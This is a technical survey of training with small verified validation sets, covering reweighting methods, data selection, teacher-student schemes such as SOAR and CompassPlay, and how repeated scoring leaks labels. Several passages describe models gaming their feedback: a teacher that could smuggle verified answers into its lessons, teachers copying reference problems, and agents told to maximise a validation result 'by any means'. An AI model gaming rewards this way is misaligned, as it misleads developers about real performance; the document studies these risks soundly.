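A positive dot product means that training on example i would lower the validation loss. A negative one means that it would raise it. The rule sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to one:

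wᵢ = max(g_V · gᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(g_V · gⱼ, 0)

The learning rate η cancels. The learner then takes its real step with these weights and computes new ones from scratch for the next batch. If no example in a batch has a positive dot product, every weight is zero and the batch contributes nothing.

Take a learner with two parameters, a validation gradient of (1, 0), and three training examples:

| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Weight |
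|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The positive values already add up to one. The weighted gradient is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.2, 0.98), or about (0.68, 0.68), while the plain average of the three is about (0.13, 0.79). With the same small learning rate, the weighted update lowers the validation loss about five times as much. It also changes the second parameter, which the validation gradient contains no information about. That change comes entirely from the training data, which is why the method can learn more than it could from the 500 labels alone.

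Ren and colleagues show that, for each layer of a neural network, the dot product is the product of two similarities. The first is between the layer's inputs for the training example and for the verified example. The second is between the changes to the layer's output that would reduce the loss on each example. Suppose the scanner has labelled a snippet as secure, but it closely resembles a snippet verified as insecure. The inputs are similar but the changes are opposite, so the dot product is negative and the snippet tends to lose its weight. A snippet that resembles nothing in the verified set has a dot product near zero, whether its label is right or wrong.

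The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Ren and colleagues assume that the training set contains the verified examples, in order to use all the available information. The verified labels are then training targets too, and are no longer held out. To keep them held out, a developer has to exclude those examples from the training batches, which the rule allows.

### Early experiments with deliberately wrong labels

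Ren and colleagues tested the one-step rule in 2018 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave 40% of the training images random labels and used 1,000 clean images to set the weights. On CIFAR-10, the rule reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training, 78.7% for ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the clean images, and 46.6% for training on the clean images alone.

But a control with no clean images did almost as well. When the researchers drew the weights at random for each batch, accuracy was 86.1%, rising to 86.6% after fine-tuning on the clean images. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making memorisation harder. So the verified labels account for little of the 19-point gain on CIFAR-10 with this kind of noise. They helped more on CIFAR-100, where the rule reached 61.3%, compared with 58.5% for random weights plus fine-tuning.

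In a second test, the researchers changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook things, and kept 10 clean images per class. Random weights now reached only 69.5% on CIFAR-10, against 86.7% for the rule, so the clean images clearly mattered. But an ordinary run stopped early and then fine-tuned on the same 100 clean images reached 85.2%, 1.5 points below the rule. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 clean images, the gap was about 4 points.

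The rule needed few verified labels. With 15 clean images in total, accuracy fell by about 2%, and using more than 100 did not improve it further. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and matched the rule at around 1,000.

### Learning a weighting function

The one-step rule calculates each example's weight separately. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a small neural network that takes an example's current training loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one input, 100 hidden units and one output, with about 300 adjustable numbers in total.

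Earlier methods also based weights on the loss, but their designers had to decide in advance whether the weight should rise or fall as the loss increased. If some labels are wrong, a high loss suggests an error, so the weight should fall. If some classes are rare, a high loss suggests an unusual example that should count for more in training, so the weight should rise. The right choice isn't obvious when a dataset has both problems. Shu and colleagues used the verified set to determine how the weight should change with the loss.

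At each training step, the algorithm first computes a trial update of the learner, using weights from the current function. It then measures how the validation loss after that update depends on the function's parameters, and adjusts those parameters to lower the loss. Finally, it updates the learner using weights from the adjusted function. The adjustment uses the same dot product between training and validation gradients, but now it changes a function that all the examples share.

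The learned weights decreased as the loss increased when labels were wrong, and increased with the loss when classes were unbalanced. On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the sellers' text, the weights rose with the loss at first and then fell, which emphasises moderately difficult images and discounts those whose labels are probably wrong.

With 1,000 clean images, Shu and colleagues reported these test accuracies, in percent:

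| Dataset and share of random labels | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned on clean images | Ren and colleagues | Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 68.1 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.1 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 80.0 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 51.1 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.9 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 58.8 |

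In the rows without noise, where weighting had nothing to correct, separate weights lost 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, while the shared function lost about 1 on each. Shu and colleagues found that separate weights fluctuated much more from one epoch to the next, which may explain the difference.

On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, setting weights with 7,000 clean images raised accuracy from 68.9% to 73.7%. The gain was smaller than in the tests with artificial errors, and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on those 7,000 images.

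A function with 300 parameters has less room to overfit the verified set than 50,000 separate weights. It must give two snippets with the same loss the same weight, so it can't give one of them more weight just because that snippet happens to help with a particular verified item. This doesn't guarantee against overfitting, because 300 parameters stored at 8 bits each could still hold 2,400 bits, far more than the 500 bits in the verified labels, and the worst-case bound from the first section would allow any gap at all. In practice, the protection comes from the simplicity of the useful curves. A developer could restrict the choice further by replacing the curve with a cutoff, dropping every snippet whose loss is above one of 20 preset values. Training one learner for each cutoff and keeping the best is a choice among 20 options, which carries only 4.3 bits.

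The restriction also limits which errors the function can correct. If the scanner always misses the same type of flaw, the learner will soon predict the scanner's wrong answer with confidence. The loss on those snippets will be low, and the function will treat them like correctly labelled ones. Shu and colleagues' results show some sign of this. When 40% of labels were changed to one of two particular other classes, their method reached 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A rival method, which used the clean images to estimate how often each class was mislabelled as each other class, reached 62.2%.

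### Selecting data for language models

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the text that language models train on. The researchers trained a 50-million-parameter network to score each piece of text by its value for training. Within each batch, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The researchers trained eight 400-million-parameter language models on the weighted text, measured their loss on held-out text, and calculated how that loss depended on the scoring network. They looked two training steps ahead, having found that looking four or eight steps ahead made little difference.

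Once trained, the scoring network filters the training data. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 10% of C4, a carefully cleaned collection of web text, 50% of a less cleaned version, and 75% of the Pile, a large, very mixed collection. They picked these shares by trying five values with a 50-million-parameter model, and the same shares worked best for models up to 1 billion parameters. The discarded text included garbled characters, scanning errors and long lists of numbers.

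In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model matched the performance of ordinary training with 46.6% less computation, including the computation used to run the filter. Training the filter took another 58.4% of the computation for one such model, so even then a developer saves computation overall only during the second training run. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the data. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, filtering the Pile raised the largest model's accuracy from 41.5% to 46.2%, while filtering C4 raised it only from 50.3% to 50.8%.

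The held-out data in DataRater was ordinary text from the same collection, not a small set of verified answers. The scoring network has 50 million parameters, but the researchers could draw fresh held-out text for each of 8,000 updates, so it had little chance to memorise any. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out text underrepresents some groups, the filter may learn to discard text about them. The filter for the Pile, which is over 97% English, gave low scores to multilingual text. In a further experiment with conversations that people had selected by hand, the scoring network strongly favoured forums and podcasts, so the choice of held-out data affects which text is selected.

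Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, differentiate through the whole training run instead of one or two steps. They call the result a metagradient. The calculation works backwards through every state of the run, and saving all the states of a large model would take too much storage. Their algorithm saves only some of them and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. For a run of T steps, divided recursively into k segments, it stores about k log_k T states and performs the training 1 + log_k T times. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and uses four times the training computation.

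To select data, the researchers give each example a count, the number of times it appears in the training set. They then calculate a metagradient for each example, which indicates whether using slightly more of it at a late training step would raise or lower the final loss on a target set. For a random portion of the examples, they add a copy of each helpful one, remove a copy of each harmful one, and train again. Standard training often produced infinite or useless metagradients, so they also adjusted the network and its settings until small changes in the data had smoother effects.

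They used this to choose fine-tuning data for a 2-billion-parameter language model from a pool of 270,679 examples. Training on the selected data instead of the whole pool raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 35.2% to 36.7% on BBH, a test of reasoning. MMLU had 18,721 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 0.4 points and the gain is probably real. BBH had 920 questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so that gain could easily be luck.

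A developer without a usable gradient can instead reward a teacher model for the learner's results.

### Fitting the validation set through the weights

If every example has its own weight, the outer loop can fit the verified set almost as closely as training on it would. Suppose the 50,000 snippets include two close copies of one verified snippet, and the scanner has labelled one copy secure and the other insecure. The one-step rule gives weight to the copy whose label matches the verified one, so the learner trains on a near-duplicate of the verified snippet with the correct label. The developer wanted this correction, but it also makes the learner's score on that verified snippet close to a training score. Where the training data contains no similar snippet, the weights can only partly imitate training on the verified one.

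Ren and colleagues prove that if the algorithm uses the whole verified set at every step, with a small enough learning rate, the validation loss never rises. They also prove that training approaches a point where the gradient of the validation loss is zero. These results are guarantees about the optimisation and don't cover new examples, though the researchers present them as a guarantee that the method works. Gradient descent on the verified labels would have the same properties.

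The metagradient experiment was an extreme case of this problem. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. The loss on separate validation examples also fell, but the gap between the two losses grew as the selection continued, and some runs overfitted. The researchers had expected this, so they used only a quarter or half of the target examples at each step. They also kept 228 and 46 further examples to decide when to stop, but found even these too few to decide reliably. On an image-and-text benchmark, where most tasks had thousands of target examples, the same method roughly doubled the previous best improvement over random selection.

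*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* used a separate weight decay for every parameter in the experiment that reached 100% accuracy on 50 validation images. Weight decay sets how strongly training pulls a parameter towards zero, and developers normally use one value for the whole network. One of the networks had more than 50 million decays, or over a million for each validation image. A strong enough decay effectively switches a parameter off, so the outer loop could shape the network in great detail. A language model with 13 million separate decays similarly reached a validation loss of almost zero on 10 validation sequences.

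The same paper has a milder and more typical example, a language model tuned on a standard text dataset. Increasing the number of tuned hyperparameters from 7 to about 1.7 million lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 69.2 to 68.2 on the validation set but only from 66.4 to 66.1 on the test set. The larger search still gave a slightly better model, but a developer who looked only at the validation score would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of about four.

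Tuning many hyperparameters can also require holding out more data. In tests with handwritten digits, the usual 10% for validation worked well with one weight decay. With a separate decay for each parameter, the best results came from using a much larger share for validation, then retraining on all the data with the decays fixed. The developer has 500 verified snippets and 50,000 weights to set, or 100 weights for every verified label. The developer can use those 500 snippets to set the weights, but will need other verified snippets to measure the result.

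### Whether the validation labels must be clean

In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (2021), Ghosh and Lan argued that the method can work without verified labels. They kept Meta-Weight-Net but fitted its weighting function using 1,000 images whose labels were as unreliable as those in the rest of the data. To make this possible, they changed the validation loss from cross-entropy to mean absolute error, which is 2(1 − p) when the learner gives probability p to the labelled answer.

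Their proof depends on a simple property of this loss. If one adds up the loss for every possible label of an image, the probabilities sum to one and the total is always 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. A constant has no gradient. Now suppose each validation label has a probability r of being replaced by one drawn at random from all K classes. The expected gradient is

(1 − r) × (gradient with the true label) + (r/K) × (gradient of the constant total)

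The second term is zero, so random errors shorten the expected validation gradient without changing its direction, and the weights depend only on its direction. This doesn't hold for cross-entropy, because its sum over all labels changes with the predictions.

The experiments agreed with the proof. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random labels, Meta-Weight-Net reached 70.4% accuracy with clean validation images, 63.0% with noisy ones, and 70.8% with noisy ones and the new loss. At 60% random labels, the three figures were 63.3%, 55.8% and 63.8%.

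Noisy labels still carry less information. With r = 0.4, the useful part of the gradient is 60% as long as with clean labels, but the random variation between examples doesn't shrink in proportion. By a rough calculation, the developer would need nearly three times as many noisy labels as clean ones to estimate the gradient's direction equally reliably. When weak labels cost almost nothing, the extra ones add little expense.

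The argument is much weaker for errors that follow a pattern. Ghosh and Lan acknowledge that their proof covers only uniformly random errors. They also tested labels changed to one or two particular classes and again found no consistent benefit from clean validation images, but those results are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels changed this way, the version with noisy validation images and ordinary cross-entropy reached 90.7% accuracy, slightly above the 90.3% with clean images, even though its weights were worse than chance at separating wrong labels from right ones. The weights therefore probably weren't responsible for its accuracy, so this test can't establish whether they need clean labels.

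Real weak labels are rarely wrong at random. If the scanner labels every instance of one flaw as secure, scanner-labelled validation snippets will contain the same error, and their gradient will favour the training snippets that repeat it. No loss function can correct this, because the labels don't contain the missing information. In Zhu and colleagues' earlier work with rule-based labels, models selected on weakly labelled validation data barely improved on the weak labels themselves, which also counts against doing without verified labels. Ghosh and Lan measured all their accuracies on clean test labels. A developer with no verified labels could use their method but couldn't check whether it had worked.

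### Hard and easy validation examples

If the developer pays for verified labels, the choice of which examples to label also matters. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) found that weights learned from hard validation examples produced better models than weights learned from easy ones.

One reason may be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For the correct answer, the gradient is p − 1, so an easy example with p = 0.99 contributes −0.01, while a hard one with p = 0.3 contributes −0.7, which is 70 times as large. Once the learner has mastered the easy examples, they have almost no influence on the weights. A validation set of only easy examples therefore soon gives a very weak signal, even though their labels cost as much to verify as those of hard examples.

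Choosing hard examples also has drawbacks. A learner with 80% accuracy fails on about 100 of the 500 verified snippets, and using only those to set the weights would leave a fifth as many labels, which are easier to overfit. Hard examples are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so the engineers need to check them more carefully. The learner will also score lower on a difficult set than on ordinary code, so the developer needs a separate random sample to measure its accuracy on ordinary code.

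## Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress on verified problems

A developer can also train a second model, the teacher, to choose or write training material for the learner, here called the student. The student trains on this material, and the developer scores the student on verified problems before and after. The change in score is the teacher's reward, and reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to provide material that earns a high reward. The methods in the previous section could only reweight existing examples, whereas a teacher can write new ones. The developer also doesn't have to differentiate through the student's training.

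### Early versions

In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained a teacher that only selected data. Training examples arrived in random batches, and the teacher chose which ones in each batch the student would use. Its reward was −log(t/T), where t is the number of batches before the student's accuracy on a held-out set first passed a threshold, and T is a fixed maximum. If T is 10,000, reaching the threshold after 5,000 batches gives a reward of 0.69, and after 2,500 a reward of 1.39. A teacher trained this way on handwritten digits then selected photographs for a different kind of network, which performed satisfactorily with about half the usual training data.

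This reward comes only once per training run, so it does little to show which of the teacher's thousands of decisions helped. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) added a reward after every decision equal to the change in the student's performance, which they call learning progress. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final performance minus the initial performance, so rewarding them doesn't change which teaching strategy is best. The teacher learns faster, though, because the feedback comes sooner.

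### Meta Pseudo Labels

In Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, the teacher supplies labels instead of choosing examples. It labels a batch of unlabelled images, the student takes one gradient step on those labels, and the algorithm measures the student's loss on a batch of images with verified labels. The feedback to the teacher is

h = η g_V · g_U

where g_U is the student's gradient on the teacher's labels, g_V is its gradient on the verified labels after the step, and η is the student's learning rate. This is the dot product from the one-step weighting rule. If h is positive, the update makes the teacher more likely to give those labels again. In practice the dot product ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000, so Pham and colleagues replaced it with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which stays between −1 and 1.

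Both models eventually train on the verified labels, but at different stages:

| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | Trains on the verified labels and also gets feedback from the student's loss on them | Trains only on the teacher's labels |
| Fine-tuning | Takes no part | Trains on the verified labels |

The finished student is therefore not an example of held-out feedback. Even before fine-tuning, the verified labels have influenced the student through the teacher's own training as well as through scores.

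The feedback itself seems to have helped. With a tenth of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method used to train the teacher reached 68.1% accuracy on its own, and the fine-tuned student reached 73.9% on the same separate test images. About 5.3 points of that gain came before fine-tuning directly on the verified labels, which added only about half a point.

### How SOAR works

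If a model fails a problem every time, reinforcement learning has no correct attempts to reinforce. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such a model can write easier problems that help it learn, using a method called SOAR.

Sundaram and colleagues had the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt each problem in three collections of competition mathematics 128 times. They kept only the problems it failed every time and split them at random into training and test halves. This gave 359 training and 360 test problems from MATH, 714 of each from HARP, and 158 of each from OlympiadBench. Some of these problems are still within the model's reach, because a problem it solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of being kept. This is how they explain the model's occasional later successes.

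The teacher and the student both start as copies of this model. Each step of the teacher's training has four parts:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, in four sets of 64. Its prompt lists broad topics, such as algebra and geometry, but contains none of the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the student train separately on each set, for ten updates each. An attempt counts as correct if it matches the teacher's answer, which nobody has checked.
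3. Each copy then answers the same 64 hard problems, drawn at random from the training half. The reward for a set is the accuracy after training minus the accuracy before, averaged over its four copies.
4. All 64 questions in a set receive that reward, the teacher is updated, and the next step starts again from the original student.

SOAR sometimes promotes a trained copy to be the new student, so that progress accumulates. It does this when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01. It finds the set with the highest reward and promotes the copy with the median reward among the four trained on that set. Later rewards measure improvement over the new student. In one run on HARP, the reward climbed from step 18 to step 27 and triggered a promotion. It then fell because the new student was harder to improve, and climbed again to trigger a second promotion around step 86. A full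 run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours.

### Why the reward is noisy

A student that can solve 1% of the hard problems will get 0.64 out of 64 right on average, and more than half the time it will get none. Suppose a good set of lessons raises its accuracy to 2%, because it can now solve another 1.5% of the problems but has lost 0.5%. The standard error of the measured change is

√((0.015 + 0.005 − 0.01²)/64)

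or about 1.8 percentage points, while the true gain is 1 point. A single evaluation can't even register a gain of 1 point, since each problem is worth 1.6.

Some of this noise comes from the student's training, because two copies trained on the same questions make different random attempts and end up different. The rest comes from which 64 problems the algorithm draws. Averaging over four copies divides the variance from training by four but leaves the variance from the draw unchanged, since all four copies answer the same problems. If each source contributed half the variance, four copies would reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.4, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to about 1.2.

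Comparing the sets with each other removes more of the noise. The teacher's update depends on how far each set's reward lies above or below the average of the other three:

Aₖ = Rₖ − ⅓ Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼ

An unusually easy draw of problems raises all four rewards, but the part of the increase they share cancels in the teacher's update. The accuracy before training is the same number in every reward, so it cancels exactly. Subtracting it matters only for promotion, which uses the rewards themselves. A draw can still favour one set over another, but the algorithm draws new problems at every step, so this tends to average out over 200 steps.

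Promotion is less well protected against luck. The threshold of 0.01 is less than one problem in 64, so a student could easily be promoted by chance, and taking the best of four sets adds selection bias. Choosing the median copy at least avoids keeping the luckiest of the four training runs. Only results on the test half can show whether the promoted students were actually better.

### Two ways of testing the result

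Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR in two ways. In the first, they took the promoted student with the best accuracy on the training half and evaluated it on the test half without further training. Only this method tests held-out feedback, because the student had trained on 128 to 256 synthetic questions and never on a verified answer. In the second, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on the questions that led to promotions and on the hard problems in the training half. The verified answers then determined which of the model's attempts training reinforced, so those answers were no longer held out.

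The scores below are the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was correct:

| Student | Trained on verified hard problems? | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | Yes | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Promoted student | No | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Fresh student, SOAR questions | Yes | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Fresh student, 128 real MATH problems | Yes | 21.8 | 11.9 |

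The promoted student solved about 65 of the 360 MATH test problems, compared with 27 for the base model. This student was within a point of the fresh student on both collections, so nearly all the benefit was available without training on the verified answers. The problems remained very hard, though, and on MATH the chance that a single attempt was correct rose only from 0.3% to 1.0%.

The promoted student also did much better than the one trained directly on the hard problems. Verified problems are more useful here for feedback than for training, because the model solves them too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. Allowing four times as many attempts per problem raised the directly trained student's score on MATH to only 12.4%. Sundaram and colleagues did not compare SOAR with fine-tuning on written solutions, which doesn't depend on the model finding a correct answer first.

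Easier real problems would often be a better choice than SOAR's questions. On MATH, adding 128 ordinary problems from the official training set worked better than adding SOAR's questions, and needed no teacher. On HARP, the two worked about equally well. SOAR therefore makes the most sense when no collection of easier problems is available, or when nobody knows which ones would help.

The promoted students also improved on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teachers. The promoted student from MATH reached 9.9% and the one from HARP 11.7%, compared with 5.8% for the base model. On the 158 test problems, this means the HARP student solved about 18 and the base model about 9.

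### Rewards that need no verified problems

Most systems in which one model writes problems for another use a reward that takes less compute. Sundaram and colleagues trained comparison teachers with one such reward. It is 0 if the student never solves the question and otherwise 1 minus the student's success rate, so it favours questions that are difficult but possible. An answer counts as correct if it matches the teacher's own.

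They then took 128 questions from each trained teacher and trained fresh students on them together with the hard problems. Students of the SOAR teachers reached 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, while students of the comparison teachers reached 14.1% and 9.6%. There were only three comparison teachers, and students learned almost nothing from one teacher's questions, while some of the others worked very well. The comparison is therefore better evidence that verified feedback makes the result reliable than that it improves the best result. Even the untrained base model sometimes wrote questions as effective as the SOAR teachers', but less consistently.

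The comparison teachers also wrote less varied questions. In a set of 128 questions, the effective number of different questions was 35 for the base model, 32 to 35 for the SOAR teachers and 11 for the comparison teachers. This loss of variety is a milder form of the collapse that self-generated rewards can cause in a model solving problems.

More recent work has had better results without verified feedback. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the teacher for questions that the student solves only sometimes, but also checks each question for completeness, consistency and duplication. Questions from an untrained teacher raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 72.4% to 75.9%, and training the teacher raised it to 78.7%. More than half of that last 2.8-point gain comes from four additional correct answers in two 30-question competitions,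 so the benefit of training the teacher is uncertain.

### Lessons with wrong answers

Most of the answers in SOAR's successful lessons were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, rated only 32.8% of the answers to the promotion questions as correct, although nearly two thirds of the questions made mathematical sense. The comparison teachers' answers were correct 55.5% of the time, but their students did worse. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that has stopped improving, the structure and variety of the questions matter more than whether the answers are correct.

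The student's reward could explain part of the gain. It gives 120 points for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one in the required format, so the student can learn to finish its work and present an answer properly even from a question whose reference answer is wrong. But students trained only on the hard problems had the same format reward and improved very little, so this can't explain most of the gain.

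The comparison between teachers doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, because their questions also differed in variety. Correcting the answers in SOAR's lessons and training new students on them would be a more direct test. Still, the result illustrates an advantage of feedback from verified problems, since a developer who filtered these lessons by accuracy would have discarded two thirds of them, including many that may have helped.

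### Replacing the training runs with gradients

SOAR needs 16 student training runs to produce four rewards. Each reward covers a set of 64 questions, so it doesn't show which of them were useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) avoids the training runs by comparing gradients. The reward for a question is the cosine similarity between the student's gradient on that question and the student's average gradient on a few verified reference problems, so every eligible question gets its own reward.

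The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks it wrote, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Compared with a reward for difficulty, the gradient reward improved average accuracy by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is less certain because the result varied by about 2.9 points between three runs. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, while 20 steps of their own version of SOAR took 109.

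*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for writing software repair tasks, with a held-out set of trusted tasks as the reference. After three rounds, the model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, up from 42.6% at the start.

These gradient rewards take less compute, but they can carry more information about the verified answers, because the teacher receives a separate, finely graded number for each question. In both systems, unlike in SOAR, a single model is both teacher and student, so a reward that changes the teacher's parameters also changes the student's. Information from the verified problems can therefore reach the student through these updates as well as through the lessons.

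### How lessons could contain the verified answers

A teacher whose reward depends on the verified answers could in principle discover those answers and put them in its lessons. Suppose its prompt included a hard problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 9. It could put the problem in ten training sets, each with a different answer. The student trained on the correct version would tend to repeat that answer and score one problem higher, which would earn the teacher a higher reward for that set. If the teacher did this for every problem, the student could eventually score 100% by training on the teacher's copy of the verified set, without learning any mathematics.

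The rewards can carry this much information. Each reward is an average of four scores out of 64, so it has 257 possible values and can carry about 8 bits. With four rewards per step, 200 steps could carry up to 6,400 bits. All 359 answers in the MATH training half would take about 3,600 bits if each were a whole number below 1,000. The real rewards must have carried far less than the 6,400-bit maximum, since scores near zero take only a few values. For the developer with 500 verified snippets, the teacher would need to try only two labels per snippet.

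Hiding the verified problems from the teacher prevents this direct copying, which has happened in practice. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the teacher sample questions in early experiments, it often just repeated them. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, the prompt contained the same theorem that supplied the reference gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of it, compared with under 1% when the reward was based on difficulty. Multiplying the reward for a new theorem by a measure of its difference from the original suppressed the copying.

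But the hidden problems may already be in the teacher's original training data. Sundaram and colleagues found that the base model solved 60% of MATH's official training problems but only 37% of its official test problems, which suggests that it had trained on some of the official training problems. So they took all their hard problems from the official test set. This makes recall less likely but can't rule it out, because the test problems are public too.

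Hiding the problems also doesn't stop the teacher from learning what the verified answers have in common. If many of them are small whole numbers, the teacher could raise its score by writing lessons with similar answers, which would help the student guess better. The test half wouldn't expose this, because its answers follow the same pattern. The gains on OlympiadBench are some evidence against this explanation, since those problems come from a different collection, but competition problems in general tend to have simple answers. A stricter test would use problems whose answers are hard to guess, or check the student's reasoning as well as its final answer.

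## How repeated feedback reveals the labels

Four problems can make a learner's validation score overstate its accuracy on the cases the developer cares about. The training data may contain copies of the validation items. Earlier scores may have given the learner information about the labels. The developer may have picked a candidate that scored well by luck. The validation items may not resemble the cases of interest. Each problem looks different on new data and has a different remedy, though people often call all four "overfitting" or "leakage".

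### Four reasons a validation score can mislead

Suppose that 100 of the 500 verified snippets also appear in the training data, with correct labels attached. A learner that gets 75% of new snippets right can memorise those 100 and score 80% overall. It still gets 75% on the 400 snippets without copies, as it does on new snippets, so a developer who can find the copies can detect the problem without new data. Near-copies, such as the same function with renamed variables, are just as misleading and harder to find. Copies can inflate the score even in a single evaluation, because the effect doesn't depend on feedback. Direct access to the validation data has a similar effect. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents that access and told them to maximise the validation result by any means, it was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

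Validation scores can carry information about the labels into the learner even when the training data contains no copies of the validation examples. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this effect in machine-learning competitions, where a team's score on the public leaderboard can keep improving while the model's true performance does not. Any gain that came from fitting those particular labels disappears on new data. The gap between the score and true performance tends to grow with the number of queries, and a search for copied examples won't detect it.

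Selection bias, such as the 4.5-point overestimate for the best of 100 equally good candidates, can occur without any feedback into training. On new data, the winner falls back to its true accuracy, and the drop is fairly predictable.

The pattern is different when the validation set doesn't resemble the cases of interest. If all the verified snippets come from web applications and the learner will check code for medical devices, it might score 80% on the validation set, 80% on new web snippets and 60% on the medical code. More verified web snippets wouldn't reveal this drop. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) also lists overfitting to benchmarks separately from the reasons results fail to transfer to the real world. The bounds below don't cover this failure, because they assume the validation items are a random sample of the cases of interest.

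If a learner scores 80% on the validation set and 70% on 500 new items from the same source, the developer can narrow down the cause of the gap by elimination. The gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Removing any copied items and scoring again shows how much they contributed, and the formula for the best of k candidates gives the likely selection bias. If a large gap remains, the learner has probably picked up label information from the scores.

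### The bound for candidates fixed in advance

Scores do the least harm when they can't influence which candidates the developer tries. Suppose the developer fixes a list of k candidates before looking at any verified label, then scores them all on n items. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a misleading score:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

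The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances, which is at most 2k e^(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list lies within ε of its true value. This is the bound used earlier to compare forms of feedback, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the same calculation.

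With 500 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.1 points for one candidate, 9.1 for 100 and 11.4 for 10,000. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds only 2.3 points because k appears inside a logarithm. The bound holds even if the candidates are not independent of one another, and it applies to whichever one the developer picks afterwards, including the winner. It is about twice the average bias of 4.5 points for the best of 100 because it limits both overestimates and underestimates for all candidates at once, for 95% of possible validation sets. To reduce the bound for 100 candidates to 3 points, the developer would need about 4,600 verified snippets.

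### Why the proof fails for an adaptive search

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate chosen without using the verified labels. If the labels influenced the candidate, its results on those items are no longer a fair sample of its results in general. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) give an extreme example in *The Generic Holdout*. A researcher records the names of 20 random people and proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The hypothesis fits the sample perfectly because it came from that sample, but a new sample would refute it.

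An outer loop that receives only scores gets much less information than it would from a list of names, but the proof fails for the same reason. The first score on 500 items has 501 possible values, and the outer loop may respond to each with a different second candidate. Two scores can lead to 251,001 different third candidates. By the twentieth query, the outer loop could be testing any of about 10⁵¹ candidates.

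The union bound has to cover every candidate that some set of labels could have led to, so k = 20 is too small, even though the developer scores only one candidate at each of the 20 steps. The labels affect which candidates the developer scores, and they might lead the search to exactly those whose scores are most misleading.

This shows only that the proof no longer works. The scores might still be accurate for some other reason, so we need an example to show that they can be very inaccurate.

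### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that gets a high score without learning anything about the task. In a slightly stronger version, the developer does the following with the 500 verified snippets:

1. Make 500 lists of answers by flipping a coin for each snippet.
2. Submit each list and receive its accuracy.
3. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%.
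4. Answer each snippet with the majority vote of the 500 lists.

The vote labels about 79% of the validation snippets correctly. The same procedure gets 50% on new snippets, because the coin flips contain no information about code and the scores contain none about the new snippets.

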